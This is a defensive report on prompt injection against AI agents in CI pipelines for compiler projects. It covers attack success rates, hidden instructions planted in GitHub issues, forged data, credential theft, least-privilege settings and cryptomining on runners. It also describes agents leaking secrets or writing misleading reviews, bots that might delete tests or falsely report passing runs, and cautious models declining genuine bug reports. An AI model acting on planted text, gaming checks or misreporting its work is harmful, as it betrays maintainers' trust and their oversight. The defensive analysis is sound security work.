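The researchers used an extended version of AgentDojo to measure how often forged data misleads a model. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with no added defences, carried out 0.2% of 935 attacks that used planted instructions. Of 108 attacks that used forged data, 49.1% succeeded. A commercial-style filter for injected text flagged about a third of the planted instructions and none of the forged data. The simulated tasks involved areas such as email and banking, so the percentages do not apply to CI. AgentDojo's poor imitation of a CI runner matters less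 in this comparison, though, because it tests whether the model misreads the data it is given.

Forged structure doesn't have to be exact to fool a language model. Ordinary software defends itself against similar attacks by escaping special characters, which marks them as plain text so that a parser won't treat them as structure. In tests on structured data from services such as GitHub, escaped quotation marks still misled six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between 31% and 43% of the time. GPT-5.2 was nearly as easy to fool when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks. A defence that tracks the origin of every piece of data stopped all the attacks in the simulated agent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

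The models in these tests date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may read structure more carefully. But most developers' figures measure how often a model follows planted instructions, and a low score on that does not show that it reads structure more carefully.

### Rates from larger tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to make 13 models follow planted instructions, enough to estimate success rates near 1%. About 8,600 attempts succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). It averaged 2.51% in the coding scenarios, where a contestant might have to make an agent add a backdoor while it fixed a bug. Among large tests, these scenarios are the closest to compiler tampering.

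The contestants had advantages that a stranger on a bug tracker lacks. They could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. But one rule lowered the rates, because in nearly every scenario an attack counted only if the agent's final answer did not reveal it. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and many of those attempts did not count because the answer revealed too much. Agents in CI often run with nobody watching, so even if an agent mentions a miner in its log, the miner keeps running until someone reads the log.

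A model's capability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific reasoning, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also notes that more capable models were not always more resistant, and recommends comparing models on security directly.

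Developers publish newer figures in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark of 1,130 strong attacks in 28 scenarios that include coding. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 0.5% on the earlier Opus 4.8. After 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 5.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports the 15-attempt rates, but its headline refers to a separate test in a web browser, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios.

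The success rate of attacks can depend more on the attacker than on the model. The card for Opus 4.8 includes a coding test against Shade, a program that adapts its attacks to its target. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The rate without those safeguards is about fourteen times the same model's rate on the fixed set of attacks. An attacker targeting a maintainer is more likely to adapt, as Shade does, than to use a fixed set.

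OpenAI has published less that a maintainer could use for this purpose. VentureBeat compared system cards and found that GPT-5.2's had no figures for how well the model's defences hold up under persistent attack. GitInject's two clean columns for GPT-5.4 are some evidence, though the reservation about five runs applies.

### From one attempt to two hundred

If each of a stranger's attempts succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, this chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 87% after 200. That rate is in the range that developers report. Anthropic gave 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards. At the 0.2% reported for Opus 5, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 33%.

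Real attempts aren't independent, as Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula gives 38% for ten, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. The 4.7% is evidently an average over some situations in which the model complies quickly and others in which it keeps refusing. An attacker who keeps trying minor variations of an instruction the agent has already refused will succeed less than 87% of the time.

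An attacker who tests the planted text in private first will succeed more often. For jobs whose prompts are public, Isbarov and colleagues could reconstruct what the model would receive and test a planted text on their own account in under five seconds. They needed the live job only to confirm a text that already worked. Khan had also tried his attack on a copy of Cline's repository. An attacker could fail 199 times in private and the project would see only one bug report, so limiting how many issues a stranger may open would not help.

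Successful attacks also tend to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition, those that had beaten Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time on the same model. The 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%. So an attacker needs to find a good attack only once and can then try it on many other projects. In September 2026, a GitHub search for Anthropic's agent alone found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to it.

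PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk, which understates the danger when an agent can change what a compiler project ships.

### What people have planted on GitHub

To find out how often people plant instructions for coding agents, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that a browser hides but an agent receives. They used language models to pick out passages addressed to AI agents, discarded those that came from projects' own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

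Of the 2,281 items that remained, 43 (2%) were attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items searched. Two thirds of the 2,281 were projects' notes to their own agents, for example to claim a task so that another agent would leave it alone. Most of the rest were also harmless. Some set the language or tone of an automated review, and others told contributors' agents to identify themselves or to keep out of sections meant for people.

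At that average rate, a tracker with 25,000 issues, roughly the size of GHC's, would have less than a 1% chance of containing a hidden attack. But attackers don't choose targets at random. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted new issues. Nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had read the project's configuration first. A compiler project that advertises a new triage agent should expect more attention from attackers than the average repository. The count is also a minimum, because it excludes instructions written in plain view and those in commit messages or configuration files. It doesn't cover GHC's GitLab either.

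The most common aim, in 19 of the attacks, was to steal the agent's secrets. Sixteen tried to use the agent for some side job, and eleven of those were near-identical issues posted from one account to get agents to promote its repositories. Eight tried to forge the agent's verdict. None of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo describe involves mining, and their list of targets includes no compiler projects. The closest to tampering was a request to a small chat-bot project whose owner had an agent implement users' suggestions. The request contained hidden instructions to build in a secret reward for the requester and conceal it from reviewers.

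Several of the 43 look like the work of security researchers. Whether they were planted for research or as real attacks, they stay dangerous for a long time. In November 2026, 34 were still online and intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed, which agents can read as easily as open ones.

Nakibly and Babo then gave all 43 attacks to five current models, with simulated tools and one response each. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out eight, one of them only in part. Seven of the eight were aimed at agents that sort issues. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to pick a small and fast model. When the researchers removed hidden comments before the model saw the text, Luna no longer did anything the attackers wanted, but the filter would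 also have removed the projects' notes to their own agents.

Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 to 16, so the attack failed on those items but the issues went unsorted. Even after the researchers removed the hidden text, Opus declined six items and Sonnet four. A compiler's issue tracker is full of crashes, memory faults and programs written to make something break, so a maintainer who chooses a cautious model should check how many genuine reports it declines.

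## Limiting the agent's triggers, tools and credentials

No model refuses every planted instruction, so a maintainer has to limit what an agent could do if it followed one. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For an agent, the maintainer decides who may start it, what it reads, which tools it has, which tokens it holds and which of its actions need a person's approval. The CI platform or the agent's software enforces most of these limits, so those still apply when the model follows a planted instruction.

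### What the limits achieved in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these limits on live GitHub jobs. They used their nine attacks that arrive in a pull request and five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, missing tests or outdated documentation. They ran each attack and task five times under every setting.

| Limit | Useful reviews | Successful attacks | Attacks that still worked |
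|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Checkout does not keep the job's token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four that corrupt the review, theft of the Gemini API key, running up the bill |
| No shell commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four that corrupt the review, running up the bill |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Two through the pull request's description, running up the bill |
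| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Inexpensive combination: token not kept, no shell, no Markdown | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One that corrupts the review, running up the bill |
| Inexpensive combination plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

Not keeping the job's token on the runner offers the best trade-off between security and usefulness. GitHub's checkout step, which copies the repository onto the runner, normally leaves the token in a file there, but one line of configuration prevents this. The change blocked three attacks and did not prevent any useful reviews. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent.

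They recommend the inexpensive combination for projects that want fully automated reviews of outsiders' changes. It did not stop the attack that runs up the project's bill, because the project pays for what the model reads no matter which tools the model has. It also did not stop one attack that uses the pull request's description to persuade the agent to overlook a security flaw.

The author filter ignores outsiders, and all nine attacks came from outsiders, so it was bound to stop them all. Isbarov and colleagues point this out, and add that the filter does not protect against a malicious configuration file that someone has already merged.

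The drops in score in the table are rough, because one failed task out of five lowers the score by 20 percentage points. Removing the shell and removing Markdown files each lost one useful review, and removing both also lost only one, so the same task probably failed each time. A compiler project whose reviewer needs to compile the code would lose far more without the shell.

The advisory-only limit prevents the agent from merging anything. None of the nine attacks aimed to cause a merge, so the test is not evidence that the limit stopped one. Even with the limit, the agent leaked credentials and wrote reviews that omitted the planted flaw. A maintainer who trusts such a review may then merge the change by hand. Preventing the agent from merging is worthwhile, provided that nobody treats its approval as evidence that the code is sound.

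### Who may start the agent

Letting only trusted people start the agent blocks the most attacks, but outsiders then get no automated service. This defeats the purpose of a bot that sorts strangers' bug reports. It matters much less for a review bot, because a maintainer can glance at an outsider's change and then request a review.

Cline's published example of a GitHub job didn't restrict who could start it, so any comment that mentioned the bot would do so. In GitInject's test, a stranger's issue got the agent, running on GPT-4o mini, to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. A maintainer can check for this fault by commenting from an account with no role in the project. If a job starts, the filter is missing or wrong.

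GitHub has made such filters easier to enforce. By default, everyone with write access to a repository can start its CI jobs. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) previewed rules that specify which people, bots and events may start jobs. The rules are now generally available. In their trial mode, GitHub reports the runs it would have blocked but lets them proceed. A maintainer can use this mode to find legitimate jobs that a rule would block, and to check that the report includes a test run from an outsider's account.

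The `pull_request_target` event needs particular care because a job that starts on it receives the repository's own token and secrets, even if an outsider triggered it (GitHub, *Securely using pull_request_target*). GitHub plans to block the event by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, unless the project has a policy that allows it. GitHub (2026) also made the checkout step refuse to fetch an outsider's proposed code in such a job. This protection doesn't cover scripts that fetch the code by other means or jobs that start on an issue comment, so a project that lets people trigger its agent with a comment is still exposed.

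An account filter also doesn't check the text the agent reads. When a trusted developer asks the agent to look into a stranger's issue, the filter allows the request and the agent reads whatever the stranger wrote.

### What the agent reads

Removing Markdown files stopped six of the nine attacks because their configuration files were written in Markdown. This would be a crude permanent rule, since it hides genuine documentation from the reviewer and misses other formats that agents load. For example, Google's software takes custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test whether these formats also carry attacks, but they warn that vendors keep adding new ones, so any list of forbidden file names will go out of date.

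It is better to load the agent's configuration only from the main branch and to show the agent any proposed change to it as ordinary text for review. A maintainer can check whether this is happening by adding a harmless, unusual phrase to a configuration file in a test pull request and then reading the prompt the model received. If the phrase appears among the project's instructions, the agent is loading the pull request's version, which an outsider could write.

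GitHub offers a broader filter in Agentic Workflows, its framework for running AI agents in CI. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, an agent on a public repository by default sees only content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. A trusted reviewer can admit other items by labelling them. If the agent sorts bug reports, a maintainer would have to label each outsider's report or loosen the filter, and loosening it would restore most of the original risk. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the framework also blocks pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository unless the project opts in.

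GitHub's framework also rewrites the text of issues and comments before the agent receives it. It removes the markup that hides comments but keeps their words, so the model can still read them. The filter that Nakibly and Babo tried on GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the hidden text instead. GitHub's framework also cuts off text at half a megabyte, but a pull request's description can hold far less than that, so this limit alone would not stop the attack that runs up the project's bill.

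Microsoft suggests telling the model in its standing instructions that everything in an issue or pull request comes from an untrusted author, and that it should refuse anything outside its one task. This is easy to do, but it depends on the model following those instructions, so Microsoft treats it only as an additional layer of defense.

### Which tools it has

An agent should have only the tools on an explicit list, but even a short list can be unsafe. Google's job in GitInject allowed five simple commands for reading and printing text, and one of them was enough to find a token. Even without a shell, an agent that can write files may leave a malicious file for a later job to run.

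A maintainer can test a tool limit by asking the agent to use a forbidden tool and then checking the log. If the log shows an error from the agent's software, the limit works. A refusal from the model doesn't show that the limit works, because the model might respond differently to a reworded request.

### Which tokens it holds

Even if the workflow doesn't keep the checkout token, other credentials can still be stolen. In one GitInject attack, the agent recovered the API key for Google's model from the running software. GitHub's framework can keep this key in a separate program outside the agent's container, which relays traffic to and from the model. This makes the key hard for a hijacked agent to steal, but code running in the container may still be able to use the model at the project's expense.

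Microsoft advises giving each automated job its own key and setting an alert for unfamiliar network addresses or sudden increases in use. With separate keys, a maintainer can identify which job leaked and cancel its key without stopping the other jobs. Automatic redaction of secrets from logs is a weaker safeguard. When Microsoft's researchers persuaded Claude to alter a key slightly before printing it, GitHub's scanner missed it. The redaction step in GitHub's agent framework also looks for exact matches.

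Access to the build cache is also a permission. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that outsiders can start now get read-only access to the main branch's cache. This should close the route through the cache from Cline's issue job to its nightly release. Jobs that only trusted people can start may still write to the cache, so a repair bot needs a further restriction, which GitHub now lets projects set for each job. These changes don't apply to GHC's GitLab, so its administrators would have to set up the equivalents themselves.

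In a security roadmap published in March, GitHub (2026) promised a more general remedy called scoped secrets. GitHub currently attaches secrets to a whole repository or organization. A scoped secret would be available only to a named branch, environment or job definition, so a job that an attacker had modified would not receive it. GitHub also plans to separate the right to change code from the right to manage secrets.

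GitHub has shipped some of this roadmap. The rules on who may start jobs are generally available, and Griffiths (2026), who works at GitHub, reported in October that files that lock the exact version of every component a CI job uses had reached public preview. GitHub planned to preview scoped secrets between June and September 2026, but it does not appear to have announced a preview. Until it does, a project can keep its release token in a separate repository that the agent's jobs can't reach.

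### Separating the agent from the power to act

Suppose Alder, the invented compiler project, wants an agent to label new issues. The agent could run in a job that can read the repository but can't write to it, and output a small structured file with a label and perhaps the number of a duplicate issue. A fixed program checks that the label is on Alder's list and that the other issue exists. A second job, with permission only to edit issues, then applies the label. If a stranger's text hijacks the agent, the worst request the program will accept is a wrong label or a false duplicate.

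This split design works because the program is ordinary code and treats the agent's output as data. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that Agentic Workflows is designed on the assumption that the agent will try to misuse everything it can reach. The framework stores the agent's requested changes until the agent has stopped. Fixed checks can limit how many pull requests the agent opens or remove tokens from its text. Separate jobs then make the changes, each with only the permission it needs.

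GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a second AI model that also checks the output for leaked secrets and malicious code before any change takes effect. This check is less dependable than the fixed program. The second model uses the same AI engine as the first by default, and its input includes the original prompt, so planted text that fooled the first model may also fool the second. Projects can add conventional security scanners at this stage, and a compiler project would be wise to do so.

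The split design also doesn't check whether a well-formed answer is true. A review that ignores a backdoor can pass every check on length and format, and a patch can be malicious even if it changes only permitted files. The design doesn't protect against excessive read access either. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a demonstration by Noma Security in July 2026, in which a public issue led such an agent to read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment.

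The design also has drawbacks. The project has to decide in advance what the agent may request, and every change has to wait until further jobs have run and another model has reviewed it. The framework is still changing. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which defines how agents request changes, was still a working draft on 1 October 2026, so a project that adopts the framework should repeat its tests after each upgrade.

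The most serious mistake is giving the agent's own job write access, which a maintainer can check for in the job's permissions. In strict mode, which is the default, GitHub's tool rejects workflows that do this. A subtler fault involves the cache. GitHub's documentation shows the agent's job saving a cache when it ends, so the maintainer should check which later jobs load it.

### How compiler projects have drawn the line

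LLVM, the project behind the C and C++ compiler Clang, has had a human-in-the-loop policy since January 2026. As proposed in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, it lets contributors use any tool, but they must label substantial generated content, read everything a model produces before asking others to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval and review tools that publish unchecked comments. It allows opt-in review tools that keep a human in the loop.

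Jakobi's original offer to GHC would probably have broken this rule, because he did not intend to check the findings he posted. Under the LLVM proposal, that would count as leaving the checking to reviewers, whose time the proposal is mainly meant to protect. The proposal covers hijacked agents in much less detail, although a ban on unsupervised action also removes many of the paths an attacker would use.

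During the discussion, one developer asked for a defined way to obtain exceptions, with a proposal, a trial period and a final decision by a small committee. Others thought the project could amend the policy when a good case arose. The bot proposed in *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot* is a test case. Bazel is a build tool that Google and some other companies use for LLVM. Most LLVM contributors maintain only the files for another build tool, CMake, so their changes often break the Bazel build, and a few engineers repair it by hand. The bot would detect a failure, write a fix, confirm that the code built, and propose the change.

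The case for letting the bot act on its own is unusually good here because the repairs are mostly mechanical, such as adding a missing item to a list. One engineer recalled that GitHub recorded one of their merged fixes as an empty change because someone else had just submitted an identical one. Supporters also observed that the bot's reviewers would be the people who already did the repairs. If the bot opened pull requests by itself, CI could finish testing each one before a human came online. The bot could change only files in the Bazel directory, and ordinary code would enforce this limit, not a request in the model's prompt.

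Opponents replied that models are good at producing changes that look right but are subtly wrong. A bot might "fix" a build by deleting a test, or claim in its description that all the tests had passed. Supporters thought a deleted test would be easy to notice in this kind of file, and that CI would check the claim. One opponent said he was looking into an odd memory allocation in what he took to be model-written code when he happened to notice an obvious error at the end of the preceding function. He read that whole function and filed several security bugs, none related to the allocation. He did not think reviewers could be relied on to catch such faults.

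The same developer also warned that once a project routinely accepts flawed code from models, a malicious contributor can slip in a vulnerability and blame the model if anyone notices. He wanted each proposal to record the exact model used and its input. Such a record would help an investigator, but a dishonest contributor could falsify it unless the project's own systems produced it.

The developers also discussed a compromise in which the bot would push its fix to a separate copy of the repository and notify the engineers. One of them would read the fix, adopt it and open the pull request under their own name, with no second reviewer required. This would slow LLVM down a little but keep a named person behind every proposal. The bot's proposer accepted the separate copy, but still considered waiting for someone to open the pull request an unnecessary delay. He also explained that the bot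 could be stopped by revoking its permissions on GitHub or asking someone with access to the machines it runs on. A project should settle how to stop an agent before admitting one.

GHC's draft policy follows a principle similar to LLVM's. Peyton Jones (2026), who circulated a revised version on 21 July, wanted it to be explicit that "every line of code has a human being standing behind it". Under the draft, a person who carefully reviews a model's output and takes full responsibility for every line counts as its author. Wolfgang Jeltsch objected that someone who only reviews code is not its author, and Peyton Jones added the words "for the purposes of this policy".

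Other objections conflicted with each other. An infrequent contributor withdrew his support because the revision no longer stated a preference for human-written code. A developer of scientific software thought other parts of the draft went too far. He objected to a rule that expected contributors to have spent substantially more time on a change than its reviewers would, saying that time spent was hard to observe and a poor guide to quality. He also objected to requiring contributors to declare their use of models, arguing that honest contributors who understood their code gained nothing from the declaration and dishonest ones could leave it out.

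That last argument also applies to security. Neither project's rules can restrain an attacker, who has no reason to follow them, or a hijacked agent, which no longer does what its operator wants. A ban on autonomous agents protects GHC only if the administrators also refuse to issue tokens to them. Duggal's proposal to require advance clearance for such agents came closer to controlling access in this way.

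### When a person's approval helps

A maintainer can be asked to approve the agent's run before it starts or its output before it takes effect. A maintainer who refuses to let the agent start stops every attack in GitInject, but approving the run doesn't clean the text the agent reads or limit what the agent can do. Isbarov and colleagues therefore gave human approval no score in their table.

The approver also has to see what the agent sees. A maintainer who reads an issue on the web page could approve it without seeing the instructions in a hidden comment. Approving one version of the text gives no protection if the agent reads another, as the Copilot flaw that Khan described showed. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the confirmation requests relied on the agent's own mistaken account of what it was doing.

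A useful approval screen would show the raw text, the exact change and the permissions of the job that will carry it out. If anyone edits the text or the code afterwards, the approval should lapse. GitHub's agent framework saves the prompt and the patch from each run, which gives maintainers most of what they need to inspect the output. They should read these before the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading one.

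Volunteers may not have time to read every outside pull request. At ten minutes each, 20 requests a week take more than three hours. GitInject does not measure how approvers behave when they are tired or hurried, but Khan's expectation that developers will eventually automate approval is plausible. If most requests are harmless and look alike, people get used to approving them. It makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that could change what the project ships, and to remove the agent's permissions where possible so that fewer actions need approval.

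### Settings for a review bot and a repair bot

Alder's review bot reviews an outsider's change only when a maintainer requests it, and each request applies to one exact version of the code. Regular contributors can request reviews of their own changes. The bot receives the proposed code and its description as text, with hidden comments removed and total length capped. It loads its configuration only from the main branch.

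The bot can read files in a copy of the repository but has no shell, no web access and no permission to write to GitHub or the build cache. The checkout step does not keep its token, and a separate program holds the model's API key, which has a monthly spending limit. A fixed program posts the review as a labelled comment, after removing anything the platform would treat as a command. The review never counts towards the approvals a merge requires, and human reviewers read the code whether or not the bot found a fault.

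Alder's repair bot needs a shell because it has to compile the code to check whether its fix works. It starts only when a build of the main branch fails or a maintainer requests it, and it never takes its task from an issue. It reads the source and the log of the failed build. The log may contain text printed by a stranger's test program, so Alder treats the log as untrusted. Each run uses a fresh machine with a time limit, restricted network access and no release credentials, and nothing from that machine enters the shared cache.

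A fixed program checks the repair bot's finished patch and rejects it if it touches files outside the agreed directories, removes a test, or changes the CI or agent configuration. If the patch passes, a separate job pushes it to a copy of the repository, using a short-lived token that works nowhere else. CI tests it there with no more privileges than an outsider's change gets. A maintainer who understands the fix then proposes it under her own name, and someone else reviews it if it affects the compiler itself. The bot may have only one open patch for each failure, and every maintainer knows how to switch it off.

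## Keeping CI runners from mining cryptocurrency

Someone who hijacked Alder's repair bot could use its shell to mine cryptocurrency on the runner without stealing a credential or changing the compiler. Criminals were mining on CI systems well before anyone attached an agent to one, and many of the platforms' defences date from that time. Those defences mostly check who requested a job, so they do little when the request comes from the project's own bot.

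### What a runner earns

A computer mines cryptocurrency by guessing. It combines a guess with a batch of recent transactions and runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number. If the number is low enough, the network pays the miner newly issued coins. Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so a machine's expected share of the new coins equals its share of all guesses. Its hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. Most miners join a pool, a service that hands out work and divides the winnings, because they prefer small regular payments to a very rare large one.

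Duggal's reply to Jakobi mentioned "mining bitcoin on the CI runners", but bitcoin would be a poor choice for an attacker. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that compute its hash function millions of times faster than a runner's processor can. Attackers on CI prefer coins whose hash functions suit ordinary processors. The best known is Monero, whose function runs small random programs and needs a lot of memory, so specialized chips have little advantage. Duggal was probably using "bitcoin" loosely, and his argument applies equally to other coins. But a maintainer who watched only for connections to bitcoin pools would miss miners for these other coins, which are the more likely attack.

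The expected income from mining is:

income per runner-hour = (runner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × coins issued per hour × price of one coin

Monero's network issues 0.6 of a coin about every two minutes, or 18 coins an hour. Monero's price and the network's hash rate change constantly. In *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (October 2022), Morin, who worked for the security company Sysdig, estimated what an attacker could earn from GitHub's free accounts. Each account came with 2,000 minutes a month, about 33 hours, on a two-core machine. Morin estimated that each account cost GitHub $15, or 45 cents an hour. To earn $137, roughly the price of one Monero at the time, an attacker would have needed several thousand accounts and used about $103,000 worth of runner time.

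At 45 cents an hour, $103,000 buys about 229,000 hours. The attacker therefore earned about 0.06 cents an hour, and the provider spent about $750 for every dollar the attacker earned. By the formula, one such runner would have made about one in four million of the network's guesses.

A maintainer can redo this calculation with the day's price, the network hash rate, and a published hash rate for the runner's processor. A runner costs so much more than it earns that the result is unlikely to change. If Monero's price rose fivefold and runners cost half as much, an hour on a runner would still cost 75 times what it earned. A higher price also attracts more miners, which raises the network's hash rate and lowers each machine's income again.

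Renting a runner to mine on it would lose money, but an attacker who uses someone else's runner doesn't pay for it. The same is true of other stolen machines. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, traced more than $8,100 in cryptocurrency to TeamTNT, a group that mines on hijacked cloud servers. Its victims' bills came to more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined.

Mining on one compiler project's machines would earn an attacker very little. At Morin's 2022 rates, a 64-core build machine would earn about 46 cents a day, or $14 a month, assuming the hash rate rises in proportion to the number of cores. That hardly justifies the work of studying one project's agent and finding a text that hijacks it. Mining pays when an attacker can repeat an easy attack thousands of times, for example by planting the same text on every project that runs the same agent. It could also be worthwhile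 as extra income for someone who had broken in for another reason.

Mining can also be a distraction. Morin mentions APT32, a hacking group that in 2020 mined on its victims' networks to help hide its spying. A maintainer who finds a miner on a runner should therefore be more concerned about what else the intruder did with the same access than about the electricity used.

### The abuse of 2021

In April 2021 GitHub reported that rising coin prices had brought a surge of mining on its CI service. Some attackers copied a public repository, added mining code to the copy and opened a pull request, so that the original project's CI ran the code. GitHub might then block the maintainers' accounts for the abuse.

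GitHub responded by deciding to penalize the account that held the copy, not the original project. It also stopped running CI on a first-time contributor's pull request until someone with write access approved the run. Each approval covered one commit, so a contributor who pushed more code needed another approval.

A month later GitLab (2021) described a similar surge in mining on GitLab.com, which was slowing down other people's jobs. It began requiring a payment card from new free users to use its runners, and checked the card with a one-dollar authorization that it never collected. In July it extended its running-time quotas to new public projects and limited free users to 50,000 minutes. That is 833 hours, more than there are in a month, so one miner could run nonstop without reaching the limit, but the quota prevents someone from running hundreds at once.

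GitLab also had to stop jobs from running after the accounts that started them were blocked or deleted. Its fixes included ending a user's pipelines when an administrator blocked the user, preventing that user's scheduled pipelines from starting, and removing ways for deleted accounts' jobs to run. A maintainer who plans to stop a misbehaving agent by blocking its account should test whether this also stops the jobs it has already started or scheduled.

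The card requirement did not apply to projects that run their own copy of GitLab, as GHC does, so their administrators had to arrange their own protection.

Checks on new accounts slowed the miners but did not stop them. Morin's figures come from an investigation of one operation, which Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. It used more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 900 on the CI service Buddy and 2,000 on the hosting service Heroku. Its software filled in registration forms through a real browser, changed its apparent location and got past CAPTCHAs. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that the operation opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute, had created more than 130,000 accounts across various hosting and cloud providers, and left bills unpaid.

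*Making Secure Software Insecure without Changing Its Code* (2022) summarizes a broader count by Li and colleagues, who found 1,974 instances of mining on 11 CI platforms. These belonged to 30 campaigns and involved 12 currencies, and some lasted as long as 33 months. Open-source projects may pay for such abuse even if nobody mines on their runners. Sysdig's Clark told TechTarget that CI providers might respond by raising prices or withdrawing their free tiers.

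### freedesktop.org and GHC

Freedesktop.org hosts open-source software for Linux desktops on its own GitLab, and companies sponsor its runners. Its announcement *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only, v2* (2023) reports several mining attempts in the first week of June 2022. On 12 March 2023 the same attackers returned and compromised every runner. The administrators did not publish how the attackers did it. They already had automated mining detection, but it evidently wasn't enough to stop the attack.

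An earlier draft, *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only* (2023), describes the administrators' first plan, which was to run jobs only for official projects and publicly list any exempted users. The version they adopted checked the user as well as the project. From 14 March, each job's log showed whether the new rule would have allowed it, but no jobs were blocked. Enforcement was due to begin by 23 March. From 16 April, only project members could run CI themselves, and occasional contributors had to ask a member to press the "Run pipeline" button. If the abuse continued, the administrators could require a more senior role than guest.

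The check was a small script that every shared runner had to fetch from a central address, so the administrators could change the rules without asking each runner's owner to do anything. The script ran before the job fetched its source code and again before the build, because a job's settings could skip the first check. Anyone who writes such a check for an agent's jobs should look for similar ways to skip it.

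GHC's developers discussed restricting their CI shortly before the attempts at freedesktop.org. Moritz Angermann wanted to limit it to approved repositories and called the matter a security concern. He acknowledged that newcomers would no longer be able to copy GHC and have CI test a change. In *gitlab spam*, Gamari (2022) replied on 17 May that he had never seen a spam account try to use GHC's CI. He thought GitLab now had a way to disable CI for new users, but was reluctant to use it without evidence of abuse.

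Gamari's position was reasonable given what he knew, since the restriction would have kept some newcomers from contributing to GHC. But he was describing only the spam accounts he had seen by that date. freedesktop.org, which used a similar system, had its first reported mining attempts about two weeks later.

### Why a trusted agent passes the checks

A platform uses a contributor's history, payment card and project membership to help decide whether to trust the account that submits a job. An agent that works for a project usually has an account the platform already trusts, and it stays trusted even when a stranger takes control of the agent through text the agent reads. The agent is then a confused deputy, meaning that it uses the project's authority for someone else's purpose.

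If the agent has a shell, it can run a miner inside the job already under way, so there is no new job for a maintainer to approve. If the agent can push to the project's own branches, its jobs do not come from an outsider's fork, and GitHub's approval rule for first-time contributors does not apply. GitHub's promise to penalize the account that holds the fork would not protect the project either, and the project itself might be blamed for the mining.

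An agent that can only start pipelines is also a risk. At freedesktop.org, a pipeline started by a member runs with that member's privileges, even if an outsider wrote the code. If a project gave an agent a member's account, an outsider could ask the agent to test their merge request. Asking for a test is ordinary and requires no hidden text, so a model's resistance to prompt injection might not prevent the attack.

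| Defence | What it checks | Effect on a hijacked agent with a trusted account |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for first-time contributors | Whether the account has contributed before | None if the agent has contributed before or pushes to the project's own branches |
| Payment card | Whether a real person or organization stands behind the account | None, because the project has already passed the check |
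| Project membership | Whether the account belongs to the project | None if the agent is a member |
| Quota on running time | How long all the jobs have run | Limits the loss but allows mining up to the quota |
| Hold on suspicious jobs | What the job appears to do | Stops some jobs, whoever submits them |

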